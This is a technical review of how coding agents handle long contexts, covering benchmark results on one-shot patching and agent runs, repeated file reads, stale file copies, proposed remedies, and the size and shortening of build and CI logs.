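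GPT-5-nano did far better as an agent, fixing 31% of tasks from the same benchmark through a simple harness that only runs shell commands. With the same harness, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 30.3% and Qwen3-32B fixed 15.2%. Most runs stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens in total, and successful runs were shorter than failed ones. Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed because they break a task into steps with short contexts, and that good agent scores are not evidence that a model can reason over long contexts.

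Many of the one-shot patches were malformed. The models had to write them as diffs, where each changed passage starts with a header giving its first line number and its line count before and after the change. The old and new lines follow. If the header or the old lines don't match the file, the patch will usually not apply. In one patch for the plotting library matplotlib, GPT-5-nano's header listed 26 old lines and 37 new ones, more than the patch contained. Other patches were for files that did not exist in the project.

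### How much of this is length?

The experiment shows that two small models could not patch large inputs in one attempt. It is much weaker evidence that input length caused the failures, mainly because Raju and colleagues report one-shot results only at 64,000 tokens. Without results for the same tasks at a shorter length, such as 10,000 tokens, we can't tell how much of the failure came from the added text.

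Some of the drop in accuracy probably came from the diff format. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) found in early trials that 7 of 9 diffs written by a model failed to apply. He then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the old passage and its replacement, and let a program find the passage and build the diff. After that, formatting caused few failures. An agent can also try again after a failed edit, because it gets an error message.

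Larger and newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *Skip the Compressor*, Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 write one-shot diffs for 300 recent issues, each from a different project. When the prompt contained exactly the files that the real fix changed, about 12,200 tokens on average, 97.7% of GPT-5.6's patches and 83.0% of Claude's applied, but the models fixed only 49.3% and 46.3% of the issues. With no code in the prompt, they fixed 8.7% and 13.0%. Even strong models with short, ideal inputs therefore fail about half the time when they have one attempt and cannot run the tests, so much of the gap between one-shot patching and agent work would exist at any length.

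*RepoReasoner* (2026) offers similar evidence. Its tasks require models to reason about how code in several files behaves, and nearly a third of them remained unsolved with an ideal input of 10,000 tokens.

Jiang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a model can still fix bugs in one attempt when the input is long. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as much of each SWE-bench Verified project as would fit in its million-token window, and the model fixed 50.8% of the bugs without tools. An agent using the same model through the OpenHands harness fixed 46.4%. LongCodeBench had measured that model at 7% with a million tokens.

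The difference seems to come mostly from the set-up. Jiang and colleagues put the files most likely to matter first, used search-and-replace edits, and told the model to quote the relevant code and reason step by step before editing. With this set-up, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of 100 tasks. It solved 9% without the step-by-step instruction, 28% without the quoting step, and 27% when comments were left in the code, which raised the average project from 1.4 to 2 million tokens. The last result is weak evidence that length itself does harm. Jiang and colleagues also generated eight patches per bug and chose one with tests and a vote, but Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 51% on the 100 tasks without this selection. Familiarity with these well-known projects from training may also have helped.

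Sam-Bodden's own small experiment varied prompt length while keeping the tasks the same. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 70 usable SWE-bench Verified tasks whose fix touches several files. With the full text of the right files, about 25,400 tokens, it fixed 27%. With only the passages around the needed edits, about 6,900 tokens, it fixed 36%. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and the shorter version also showed the model where to edit. Rerunning the shorter version with the same prompts changed the outcome of six tasks, or 9%, so differences of a few percentage points between single runs are weak evidence on this benchmark.

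It is unclear whether length itself causes these failures. Raju and colleagues note that their failed runs may have been longer because the bugs were harder. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 SWE-bench Verified runs in which an agent reached the right code but edited it badly. In 29.1% of them the agent thrashed, and these runs were longer, probably because of the thrashing. In another 10.6% the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it with later changes, which was no more likely in long runs than in short ones.

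SWE-bench Verified is a poor place to look for effects of length, as Raju and colleagues say, and this is still true with stronger models. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.2% of the benchmark's bugs, using 24.5 steps and 367,000 tokens per run. The token total seems to count the history again on every call, so the average call would be about 15,000 tokens. Runs are longer on SWE-rebench, a similar benchmark with newer issues. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem there, or about 52,000 tokens per call.

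### The same task at growing length

A cleaner test for agents keeps the task the same and adds material. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) does this with 15 office tasks, such as collecting a student's final exams from a course website and email into a spreadsheet. It lengthens a task by adding courses, announcements and messages without changing the instructions, and measures length as the number of tokens an agent would have to read to see everything relevant. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 75 runs that ended with exactly the right result.

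| Model (window) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (400K) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1.05M) | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (130K) | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

By the 80% rule, the usable length was 32,000 tokens for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and 16,000 for Gemini 3 Flash, less than 2% of its window. The real contexts were somewhat longer because they also held instructions, tool descriptions and the model's own output. At 256,000 tokens, the material exceeded the windows of Claude and DeepSeek and the harness cut off the oldest part, so their results in the last column reflect both context rot and missing text, though their accuracy was already falling well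 before that length.

Zeng and colleagues also read the runs and found that, with more material, agents forgot constraints from the instructions, changed small facts as they copied them, and reasoned less well across several sources. The agents also stopped searching too soon. For most models, the number of tool calls levelled off beyond 96,000 tokens even though there was more to read. A coding agent would fail in the same way if it stopped searching before it opened a file it needed.

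Even here, the amount of work grew along with the length. An agent with ten times as many courses has ten times as many records to get right, and one mistake fails the task. Even without context rot, an agent that handled each record correctly 99% of the time would finish 20 records without an error in 82% of runs, but 200 records in only 13%.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of text length. Nine models followed chains of 2 to 32 simple instructions, such as updating account balances. In one condition, the full history stayed in the context. In another, the harness shortened the history and carried the current state forward. In a third, all the instructions arrived in a single prompt.

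The success rate, p, fell as the number of steps grew in every condition, and it fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal measured the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log odds by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one. At these rates, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at 4 steps would succeed 52% of the time at 32 steps with the full history and 34% with the shortened one. With the single prompt, the log odds fell by about as much per doubling as with the full history (0.40), but from a lower starting point.

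Mittal concludes that accuracy falls because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The result is good evidence that errors accumulate over long runs and that cutting the history can do more harm than good. It is weaker evidence about long contexts, because 32 short instructions take up little of any window. The tasks were also artificial, and the commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and old.

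*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also found that shortening an agent's history can hurt. When a harness compressed the history at smaller and smaller sizes, the average pass rate fell, the agent needed more steps than with its full history, and results varied more between runs. Cutting a history down to the usable length therefore helps only if it still contains what the agent needs.

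In these results, accuracy still falls in leading models from late 2025, but the tasks are not code and some of the fall is due to the extra work. For newer models, the one-shot tests cover only short inputs. Claude Opus 5 fixed 46.7% of Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues' issues when given about 27,100 tokens of code that it had mostly chosen itself, and 46.3% when given 12,200 tokens of exactly the right files, so the extra text did not visibly reduce accuracy at that size. The median call in *TraceLab*'s everyday sessions is about five times as large.

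## Why do agents read the same files again and again?

Coding agents spend most of their tokens on reading, and much of that reading is repeated. *SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorted by type the commands that Mini SWE Agent, a minimal research agent, issued with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Reading and searching files took 76.1% of the tokens, running programs 12.1% and editing 11.8%.

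In Park and colleagues' benchmark runs, searches such as listing a directory or running grep accounted for 43% of turns and 28% of the cost. The share of turns is probably lower for coding alone, because nearly half of the runs (3,200 of 6,900) looked up answers in a large collection of documents, and searches took 57–89% of turns in those runs. If the 43% average counts every run equally, searches took about 30% or less of turns in the coding runs.

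Agents use little of what they read. Park and colleagues counted a line as used if the agent later referred to it, and found that agents used 29% of the tokens from file reads, close to the 27% for all tool output.

### How many reads are repeats?

*CORVUS*, a paper by researchers at Amazon and Purdue University, reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 reread files on 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. Of its 3,207 file reads, 834 (26%) were of files it had already opened in the same run. Each repeat added another full copy of the file to the context.

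Some of those repeats made sense because the file had changed in between. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts only requests for lines that the agent had already received and that had not changed since. Over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini made 1,875 such requests and MiniMax M2.5 made 5,840, or about one for every five model calls in both cases. The rate was the same when MiniMax M2.5 ran in Codex, so the problem is not confined to bare research harnesses.

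*CORVUS* gives three reasons why agents reread files: the earlier copy is buried in a long context, the file has changed, or the agent wants to check its own edit. Agents also reread a file when the harness has deleted the earlier copy from the context.

The first reason is the most likely explanation for the requests in the stricter count, since the lines had not changed and were usually still in the context. Nobody has shown directly why models reread text they already have. They may fail to find it among the surrounding text. They may also reread it because an edit has to quote the old code exactly, and that is easier from a fresh copy at the end of the context.

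Deleting tool output from the context can cause far more re-reading. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes a system that removes older output and lets the agent request it again. In an ordinary coding session, the agent asked for only one item back, a plan it needed throughout. In a 681-turn session, it made 659 requests because the system had removed almost everything and the agent needed almost all of it.

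Agents also spend a large share of a run checking their work. Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) found in *FlowPlan* that Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 used about two-thirds of its tokens on SWE-bench Pro after its first substantive edit. It made about 31 more calls to re-read files, review its changes and run tests. In one run on the automation tool Ansible, the agent opened the right file on its second call but made its first edit on the 29th, then spent another 21 calls testing and checking. Late calls use the most tokens because each one includes the whole history. Some of this checking is useful, since a failing test can reveal a bad fix.

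### Outdated copies

When a file changes, the agent's history still contains the old version. *CORVUS* gives an example from Hugging Face's transformers library. The agent read and edited `speech_recognition.py`, then tried a second edit, quoting the passage it wanted to replace from its first reading. The first edit had already changed that passage, so the editing tool could not find it and the second edit failed. To recover, an agent has to read the file again, which leaves two versions of it in the context along with the error message.

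Unlike a failed edit, a mistake based on an outdated copy of a file may produce no error message. In a test in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read a shop's settings, which gave free shipping to orders of 100 or more. The researchers then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether an order of 60 qualified, the agent said no. An agent that wrote the old threshold into new code would make the same mistake, and no tool would report an error. Files can easily change without the agent seeing it when a developer or a second agent is working on the same project.

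Some harnesses guard against part of this. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that records when the agent last read each file. If the file has changed since then, the harness rejects the edit and tells the agent to read the file again. This adds a read but stops the agent from overwriting someone else's work. The check covers only the file being edited, so an agent that reads the shipping threshold in one file and uses it in another gets no warning if the first file changes.

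Rules that require an agent to read a file before editing it cause some re-reading. Claude Code used to require a separate read even if the agent had just viewed the file with grep. According to its documentation, a grep of that single file is now enough.

### Costly runs and messy code

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt every SWE-bench Verified task four times in the OpenHands harness. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Within each task, the more expensive runs had many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

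Accuracy was also lower on the tasks that used more tokens, but this would happen even if re-reading did no harm, because hard tasks take more work and fail more often. Comparing runs of the same task controls for difficulty, but it still does not show that re-reading causes failures, because an agent that starts with a wrong idea about the bug will probably read more and fail more.

On the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 viewed and edited files less often, while about half the file actions of Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 repeated an earlier action on the same file. All eight are older than today's leading models.

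How clean the code is also affects how often agents reread files. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compares six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in cleanliness. For three pairs, agents degraded a clean project by copying helper functions into the code that calls them, duplicating logic and adding dead code. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messier project. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then did 33 tasks ten times on each version, 660 runs in total.

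The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code, and used 7.1% fewer input tokens on the clean code. The largest difference was that it went back to files it had already edited 34% less often on clean code, and 51% less often on tasks that spanned several modules. In one Java library, the messy version handled every type of instruction in two blocks of code several hundred lines long. The clean version split each block into about ten named functions, so the agent could find the right one with grep, and it used 35% fewer input tokens on that task.

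The overall token saving is uncertain. Of the 27 tasks where Trivedi and Schmitt expected an effect, the clean version used fewer tokens on 16 and more on 11. Chance alone would give a split at least that favourable more than one time in five. Among runs of the same task on the same code, the one that used the most tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest.

The drop in returns to edited files is better supported because it appeared in all six pairs, though its size ranged from 7% to 69%. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, whose product defined "clean" in this experiment. They also chose the repositories, created the tasks, and reported results for only one model.

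### Four remedies

CORVUS, a system proposed in the paper of the same name, keeps one up-to-date copy of each opened file in the context. When an agent opens a file, the harness adds the file to a list and puts a short marker in the history instead of the file's text. Before each model call, the harness reads every listed file from disk and puts the current text at the end of the prompt.

Ledger, a system by Wang, Xu and colleagues, leaves the history unchanged and keeps a separate record of which lines the agent has seen, which files have changed since, and which commands it has run. It adds a short summary of this record to the end of each prompt and checks every command before it runs. If the agent asks for lines it has already seen and that have not changed, Ledger points it to the earlier output instead of running the command. If the agent then asks for the same lines again, Ledger provides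 them. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, Ledger runs the test and adds a warning.

SWE-Pruner can shorten the output of read and search commands. The agent can attach a question, such as "How is authentication handled?", to a command. A small model then scores every token of the output for relevance to the question, averages the scores for each line, and passes on only the lines whose average is above a threshold. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the full output.

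FlowPlan has the agent plan an edit on a graph of the function it suspects, then checks the edit against the plan. In one version, each node is a block of statements and each arrow is a possible next step, such as one outcome of an `if`. The agent states the change it intends, for example a new check before a certain block, and edits the code. A program then rebuilds the graph and compares it with the plan. If they match and the agent has changed no other function, the agent can stop.

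This check is weaker when a fix doesn't change the graph. Replacing the cut-off with proper rounding to fix the online shop's rounding bug would probably change one line and no branches, so FlowPlan could confirm only that the edit was in the planned place.

### What the remedies save

The table compares the same agent and model with and without each remedy. The FlowPlan rows are for the version described above.

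| Remedy | Agent and model | Tasks | Solved without | Solved with | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORVUS | Basic agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 573 | 25.8% | 24.6% | −18% to −45% |
| CORVUS | Basic agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 573 | 28.1% | 29.5% | −43% to −50% |
| Ledger | Mini SWE Agent, GPT-5 mini | 500 | 56.2% | 64.2% | −16% |
| Ledger | Mini SWE Agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 75.8% | 81.0% | −53% |
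| Ledger | Codex, MiniMax M2.5 | 500 | 74.8% | 78.2% | −33% |
| SWE-Pruner | Mini SWE Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | 70.6% | 72.0% | −23% |
| SWE-Pruner | Mini SWE Agent, GLM-4.6 | 500 | 55.4% | 56.6% | −38% |
| FlowPlan, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 158 | 43.0% | 46.8% | −53% |
| FlowPlan, SWE-bench Pro | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 158 | 52.5% | 56.3% | −28% |
| FlowPlan, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 218 | 61.0% | 58.7% | −68% |
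| FlowPlan, SWE-bench Verified | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 218 | 73.9% | 70.6% | −27% |

All four remedies save tokens, but only Ledger clearly raised the share of tasks solved. The changes in solve rate for CORVUS and SWE-Pruner are small enough to be due to chance.

It is unclear why Ledger helps so much. In Codex, it cut redundant re-reads by only 6%, yet the agent solved 17 more tasks, so most of that gain probably came from something else, such as the warnings about repeated tests. With GPT-5 mini, the agent solved 281 tasks without Ledger, 320 with only the summary, 321 with only the command check, and 321 with both. Either part may be enough alone, or something may have gone wrong in the baseline run. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 40 tasks, but Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

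CORVUS would probably save less money than its paper reports. The paper puts the average cost per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $5.27 without CORVUS and $2.62 with it. Those figures match charging the full list price for every input token, but Park and colleagues put the price of cached text at 5–10% of the normal price. CORVUS places the files after the history, which grows each turn, so the cache can't reuse even unchanged files.

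Suppose the listed files come to 10,000 tokens. Over the 28 calls that Sonnet 4.5 averaged with CORVUS, they would add 280,000 tokens at full price. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much, so the same money would cover 2.8 million of them, more than the 1.7 million tokens that the run without CORVUS sent in total. With caching, CORVUS could therefore cost more than the plain agent, even though it uses less of the window.

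Pruning can also lead to more reading. When Wang, Shi and colleagues had agents answer questions about three codebases, GLM-4.6 took 29–41% more turns with SWE-Pruner because it opened more files before answering, though the model still used fewer tokens overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about as many turns with the pruner as without it.

FlowPlan's main weakness is that it checks the edit against the agent's own plan, which may be wrong. Sepidband and colleagues compared Haiku 4.5's plans with the reference fixes. The edit matched the plan in 91% of sessions, but the plan matched the reference fix, at least in part, in only 59%. Some of the plans that didn't match were valid alternatives. FlowPlan solved slightly fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified and slightly more on SWE-bench Pro. None of these differences was statistically significant, but a test on about 200 tasks could miss a loss of a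 few points.

Sepidband and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, an agent that was not allowed to run any code, which sometimes saved more tokens than FlowPlan. With Sonnet 5 on SWE-bench Verified, it used 44% fewer tokens than the ordinary agent, while FlowPlan used 27% fewer. It solved about as many tasks as the ordinary agent (75.2% against 73.9%). These results may reflect the benchmark more than the value of testing, because the benchmark's bugs come from well-known projects and many need only a small fix.

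Stronger models may have less to gain from remedies such as FlowPlan. On SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 used 1.15 million tokens per task without any remedy, compared with 3.7 million for Haiku 4.5, and FlowPlan reduced Sonnet 5's token use by a smaller percentage. But newer models do not always read less. With the basic agent in the CORVUS test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 14 turns per task across the 382 tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 averaged 45.

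Park and colleagues tested a harness with GPT-6 Luna, a current small model. The harness replaced lines that had already appeared in earlier output with pointers to the first copy, and removed whitespace and other filler. On 100 coding tasks, this cut the tokens read from the cache by 6% and the cost by 5%. Exact repetition therefore seems to be a small part of this model's context on benchmark tasks. Those runs averaged 32 steps, and the share may be larger in everyday sessions, which average more than 80 calls.

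## How large are build and test logs in practice?

Build and test logs are the standard example of text that takes up too much of an agent's context. Published sizes for tool output and logs differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because researchers measured different things.

### What the tools print

Most developer tools print their progress to show a person watching the screen that something is happening. A package installer prints several lines for each package as it downloads, unpacks and configures it. A build tool prints a line, or the full compiler command, for each source file. A test runner prints a name or a mark for each test, then the details of any failures. Nearly all of these steps succeed even when the job fails, so most lines describe successful steps.

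Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two typical examples of such output in *A Self-Evolving Framework for Efficient Terminal Agents via Observational Context Compression*, which describes TACO, their system for shortening it. In the first, an agent installed the statistics language R, which brought in over 200 other packages. Almost every line was a message that the installer was unpacking or setting up one of them, but the agent only needed to know whether the installation had worked. The output reached the agent in pieces, two of them exactly 10,071 characters long (about 2,500 tokens), so the harness probably cuts it at around 10,000 characters.

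In the second example, an agent compiled SQLite with a command that printed 6,519 characters (about 1,600 tokens), including a list of more than 100 source files copied from one directory to another. The most useful line was the last one, a compiler command with the options the task required.

A continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests a project automatically after each change, also records its own setup work in the log, such as preparing a fresh machine and downloading the project's dependencies. Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026), in *LogSieve*, labelled every line in the logs of 20 failed CI runs of Android projects. On average, 42% of a log's lines were irrelevant to the failure, but the share ranged from 11% to 85%. The remaining lines included summaries of individual build tasks as well as errors.

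Log formats vary between projects. *PhantomRun* (2026) describes the logs of four embedded-software projects. One begins with the project's own command-line tool, which starts two other build tools, and another mixes the output of a Python build system with compiler messages.

### Where the first error is

The invented log below is from a build of 640 steps that runs several compilers at once.

```
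[211/640] Building CXX object net/socket.cpp.o
[212/640] Building CXX object net/tls.cpp.o
FAILED: net/tls.cpp.o
c++ -Iinclude -O2 -c ../net/tls.cpp -o net/tls.cpp.o
../net/tls.cpp:14:10: fatal error: openssl/ssl.h: No such file or directory
[213/640] Building CXX object net/url.cpp.o
ninja: build stopped: subcommand failed.
```

The fifth line shows the cause, a missing header file. It follows 211 successful steps, and another success appears after it because a second compiler was still running. The last line shows only that something failed. On a machine with 64 processor cores, dozens of other steps might finish after the error and push it further from the end of the log.

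One cause can also produce many errors. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well agents compile open-source projects, includes a ten-year-old image-processing project that used the constant `CV_LOAD_IMAGE_COLOR`. Newer versions of the OpenCV library lack this constant, so the compiler printed a separate error, with the source line, for each use. The agent replaced the name throughout the affected files, and the project compiled.

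In another case, one error caused a second that looked unrelated. Git refused to fetch part of the source code because a different user owned the directory, and `make install` later failed because it had no rule for that target. An agent that worked only on the second error could not fix the build. Because an early error can cause later ones, *PhantomRun* classifies each failed build by its first fatal error.

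*ComBench* (2026) notes that one compiler error can span several lines, because the compiler may add explanatory notes and an include stack, the chain of files that led it to the faulty code. The cause may also be outside the lines marked as errors. *LogSage* (2025), a system for diagnosing CI failures, includes several lines before and after each suspicious line because the error lines alone are often not enough to diagnose the failure.

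Most test runners continue after a failed test and print the failure details together at the end, so the last few hundred lines of a test log often hold what an agent needs.

### Short output in published runs

Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, measured tool output in 600 published runs. The runs used two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax M2.5, each in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with 150 runs for each combination of model and harness. The tasks were real issues from projects in nine programming languages.

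The median output was between 118 and 286 tokens long, depending on the pairing, and nine out of ten outputs were under about 1,300 tokens. The longest output in each group ranged from 12,854 to 33,494 tokens. Kumar and Pandey place the large build log often cited in papers on this subject near the 99th percentile.

Edits returned more text than logs did. After each edit, the editing tool in these harnesses shows the agent the changed part of the file. Edits made up 30% of turns and 52% of the tool output, averaging 787 tokens each. Reading files and running commands made up 67% of turns and 44% of the output, averaging 294 tokens. This pattern depends on the harness. In the Mini SWE Agent runs discussed earlier, where the agent edits files with ordinary shell commands, editing used only 12% of the tokens.

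These figures probably understate how often long logs cause trouble. The collection leaves out runs that reached the turn limit, and Kumar and Pandey point out that these would include runs where an agent got stuck re-reading a large log. The harnesses also cut long output before the agent sees it. SWE-agent's default limit is 100,000 characters, or about 25,000 tokens, so a much longer log could not appear whole in its runs. Across all 600 runs, 518 outputs were marked as cut by the harness. That is under 1% of outputs, but 367 runs contain at least one.

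By the same arithmetic, an output at or above the 99th percentile in size will come up about once per run, since these runs average about 94 turns.

### Long logs in continuous integration

Oin (2026), in *LogDx-CI*, collected the logs of 35 real failures from GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, including failed tests, compile errors, failed installations and timeouts. The logs range from 27 lines to about 200,000, the most the collection allowed, with a median of about 5,000. The full logs average 275,248 tokens.

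CI logs use many tokens per line, partly because GitHub puts a timestamp at the start of each line. The last 200 lines of Oin's logs average about 6,100 tokens, or 30 per line, and the logs that Barnes and colleagues studied average 36. At 30 tokens per line, the median log would be roughly 150,000 tokens. That is more than the smallest window in Lindenbauer and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's input limit. A 200,000-line log would be about 6 million tokens and would not fit in any current window.

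According to Oin, most of the logs exceed the usable window of even long-context models once instructions and tool descriptions are added. This can't be true of the hard limit for million-token models, since the median log leaves most of that window free. It may be true of the usable length, which for leading models of late 2025 was often 32,000 tokens or less on tasks other than code.

The sample probably leans towards long logs, because 12 of the 35 cases belong to sets that Oin labels "stress". Barnes and colleagues chose 20 logs at random from a sample of 100 failed runs, with at most one per project, and these logs were much shorter. By the figures in their table, the median log has about 390 lines and 14,000 tokens, and the largest has 100,344 tokens. Even so, six of the 20 are longer than the longest tool output in Kumar and Pandey's data.

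Individual cases can be larger. *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025) mentions a project whose logs ran to over 20,000 lines. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that early versions of the OpenDev agent kept all tool output in the history, and that one long test suite could use 30,000 tokens in a single call. That figure is the developer's recollection rather than a measured average, but it is close to the largest output that Kumar and Pandey found.

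### Why both sets of figures can be right

Kumar and Pandey counted the output of one tool call, while Oin and Barnes and colleagues counted whole CI logs. A CI log combines the output of every command in the job, from machine setup to the last test. An agent that ran the same commands one at a time would receive that output in pieces, most of them short.

The published runs also took place in environments where the project and its dependencies were already installed. An agent fixing an issue there might read a few files, change one and run a handful of tests. An agent that has to compile a project from source or set up its dependencies will produce much longer logs, and an agent asked why a CI job failed may start by downloading the whole log.

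Output size also depends on the harness. Kumar and Pandey argue that the typical output is short because of the design of the tools in SWE-agent and similar harnesses, not because the harnesses cut long output. The tools show part of a file, list search results or run a particular test, and each returns a few hundred tokens. An agent that runs ordinary shell commands gets whatever the command prints, up to the harness's limit.

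Everyday use seems to fall between the two. In *TraceLab*, the median call added 857 tokens of new input in Claude Code sessions and 886 in Codex sessions, several times the median output in Kumar and Pandey's runs. One call in ten added more than 5,342 tokens in Claude Code and 8,310 in Codex. These figures include the user's messages and often the model's previous output, and the largest also include old text that the provider had dropped from its cache. Dropped text is rarer in calls that reused 128,000 to 256,000 tokens from the cache, but one in a hundred of those calls still added more than 10,100 tokens in Claude Code and 21,000 in Codex. *TraceLab* does not separate logs from other text, so some of these large additions may be files.

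Low-value text can also add up even when no single log is huge. Ren and colleagues sampled 50 runs on Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks often involve installing or building software. When they picked out the useful text by hand, they could remove 24.6% to 44.1% of the tokens sent to the model, depending on which model was used.

### Compiling projects from source

Long logs should do the most harm when an agent compiles an unfamiliar project, because this usually takes several attempts and each one prints a new log. *CXXCrafter* (2025) describes four programmers who tried to compile the top 100 open-source C and C++ projects. They built all but 14 and resolved 384 errors, nearly five per project. If an agent needed six full builds for one project and each printed 10,000 tokens, it would collect 60,000 tokens of logs, about half of a 122,000-token window.

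Build-Bench tests whether agents can build C and C++ projects from source. Zhang and colleagues filtered out coursework and projects with fewer than 50 stars on GitHub, then drew 385 of the remaining projects at random. Graduate students with experience in systems research tried to build them all, and the 148 they built successfully became the test set. Unlike in the issue-fixing tasks, each attempt starts in a fresh Linux container with few packages installed. The researchers listed the program files that a correct build of each project produces. A strict success requires all of these files, and a flexible success requires at least one.

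The researchers' own agent, OSS-Build-Agent, first uses a model to gather build instructions from the project's README and the pages it links to. One agent then writes commands, a second runs them, and the first revises them after each failure.

| Method | Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHCC, a program with fixed rules | none | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| One attempt, no feedback | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 39.9% |
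| CompileAgent, an earlier agent | GPT-4o | 50.7% | 56.8% |
| OSS-Build-Agent | GPT-4o | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| OSS-Build-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.6% | 73.0% |

These models are well behind today's, so their success rates are out of date. The reasons for the failures are more useful here, and Zhang and colleagues attribute none of them to log length. The most common reason was a missing package or a wrong version. Agents also gave up after a few attempts, ignored a second way of building the project, or put command options in the wrong order. One agent ran the build tool in the wrong directory and stopped, although the error message was one line long and the file it needed was in a subdirectory.

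They remark that compilation errors are often "long, verbose, and nested", so finding the root cause may take several tries, but they come no closer to blaming the logs. In three runs with GPT-4o, strict success rose from 45.6% to 54.7% to 58.8% as the average number of repair attempts rose from 4.8 to 6.9 to 8.4. Three runs are too few to show that the extra attempts caused the improvement, and the agent also found different instructions in each run.

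Missing information seems to have mattered more than too much text. With o3-mini, OSS-Build-Agent had a strict success rate of 48.0% without the step that gathers build instructions, 63.1% with it, and 68.2% when the researchers supplied the correct instructions. With GPT-4o, the agent used about 87,000 input tokens per project across all its calls, which is less than one 128,000-token context window, so a typical run never came close to overflow. A few long runs may have.

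Ren and colleagues found a similar result on CompileBench, another set of compilation tasks. MiniMax M2.5 solved 75.0% of them with or without TACO, which cut token use by 22%. Success rates varied by about eight points from run to run, so the test could have missed a small effect on success.

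## How can a log be shortened without losing the error?

A harness can shorten a log before any of it enters the agent's history. At that point the reason the command failed is still unknown, and the cause may be one line in thousands.

### Six methods on one log

Suppose the build from the previous section, which stopped because a header file was missing, ran in CI on a 64-core machine. The job printed 1,500 lines, or about 45,000 tokens at 30 tokens per line. Here are some of those lines, with line numbers added.

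```
 412  Setting up liberror-perl (0.17029-2) ...
1112  [212/640] Building CXX object net/tls.cpp.o
1113  FAILED: net/tls.cpp.o
1114  c++ -Iinclude -O2 -c ../net/tls.cpp -o net/tls.cpp.o
1115  ../net/tls.cpp:14:10: fatal error: openssl/ssl.h: No such file or directory
1116  [213/640] Building CXX object net/url.cpp.o
1117  ../net/url.cpp:88:9: warning: unused variable 'port'
1499  ninja: build stopped: subcommand failed.
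1500  ##[error]Process completed with exit code 1.
```

The first 900 lines record package installation, and the next 212 list the compile steps, one per line. Another 383 lines follow the error, mostly warnings from the other compilers that were still running.

The simplest method is to keep the end of the log. The last 200 lines take up about 6,000 tokens, but they start 186 lines after the error. The agent would see that the build failed, along with many unrelated warnings. On a machine with one core, the last ten lines would have been enough.

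A filter can instead search for words such as "error" and "failed" and keep a few lines around each match. With three lines before and eight after, it would keep 57 lines here, about 1,700 tokens, including the one that matters. It would also keep lines about the `liberror-perl` package and a successful step that compiled `net/error.cpp`. If the warnings had been about a function called `on_error`, the filter would have kept most of them too.

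Other tools apply a separate rule to each command. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes RTK, an open-source program that adds a hook to the agent's shell tool. The hook rewrites every shell command to run through RTK, which condenses the output before it reaches the agent. A rule for the package installer could reduce 900 lines to one, and a rule for the build tool could replace the successful steps with a count and keep the failed step in full. This works well if the agent runs the install and the build itself, but if it downloads the finished log and prints it with `cat`, the command doesn't show which tool wrote each line.

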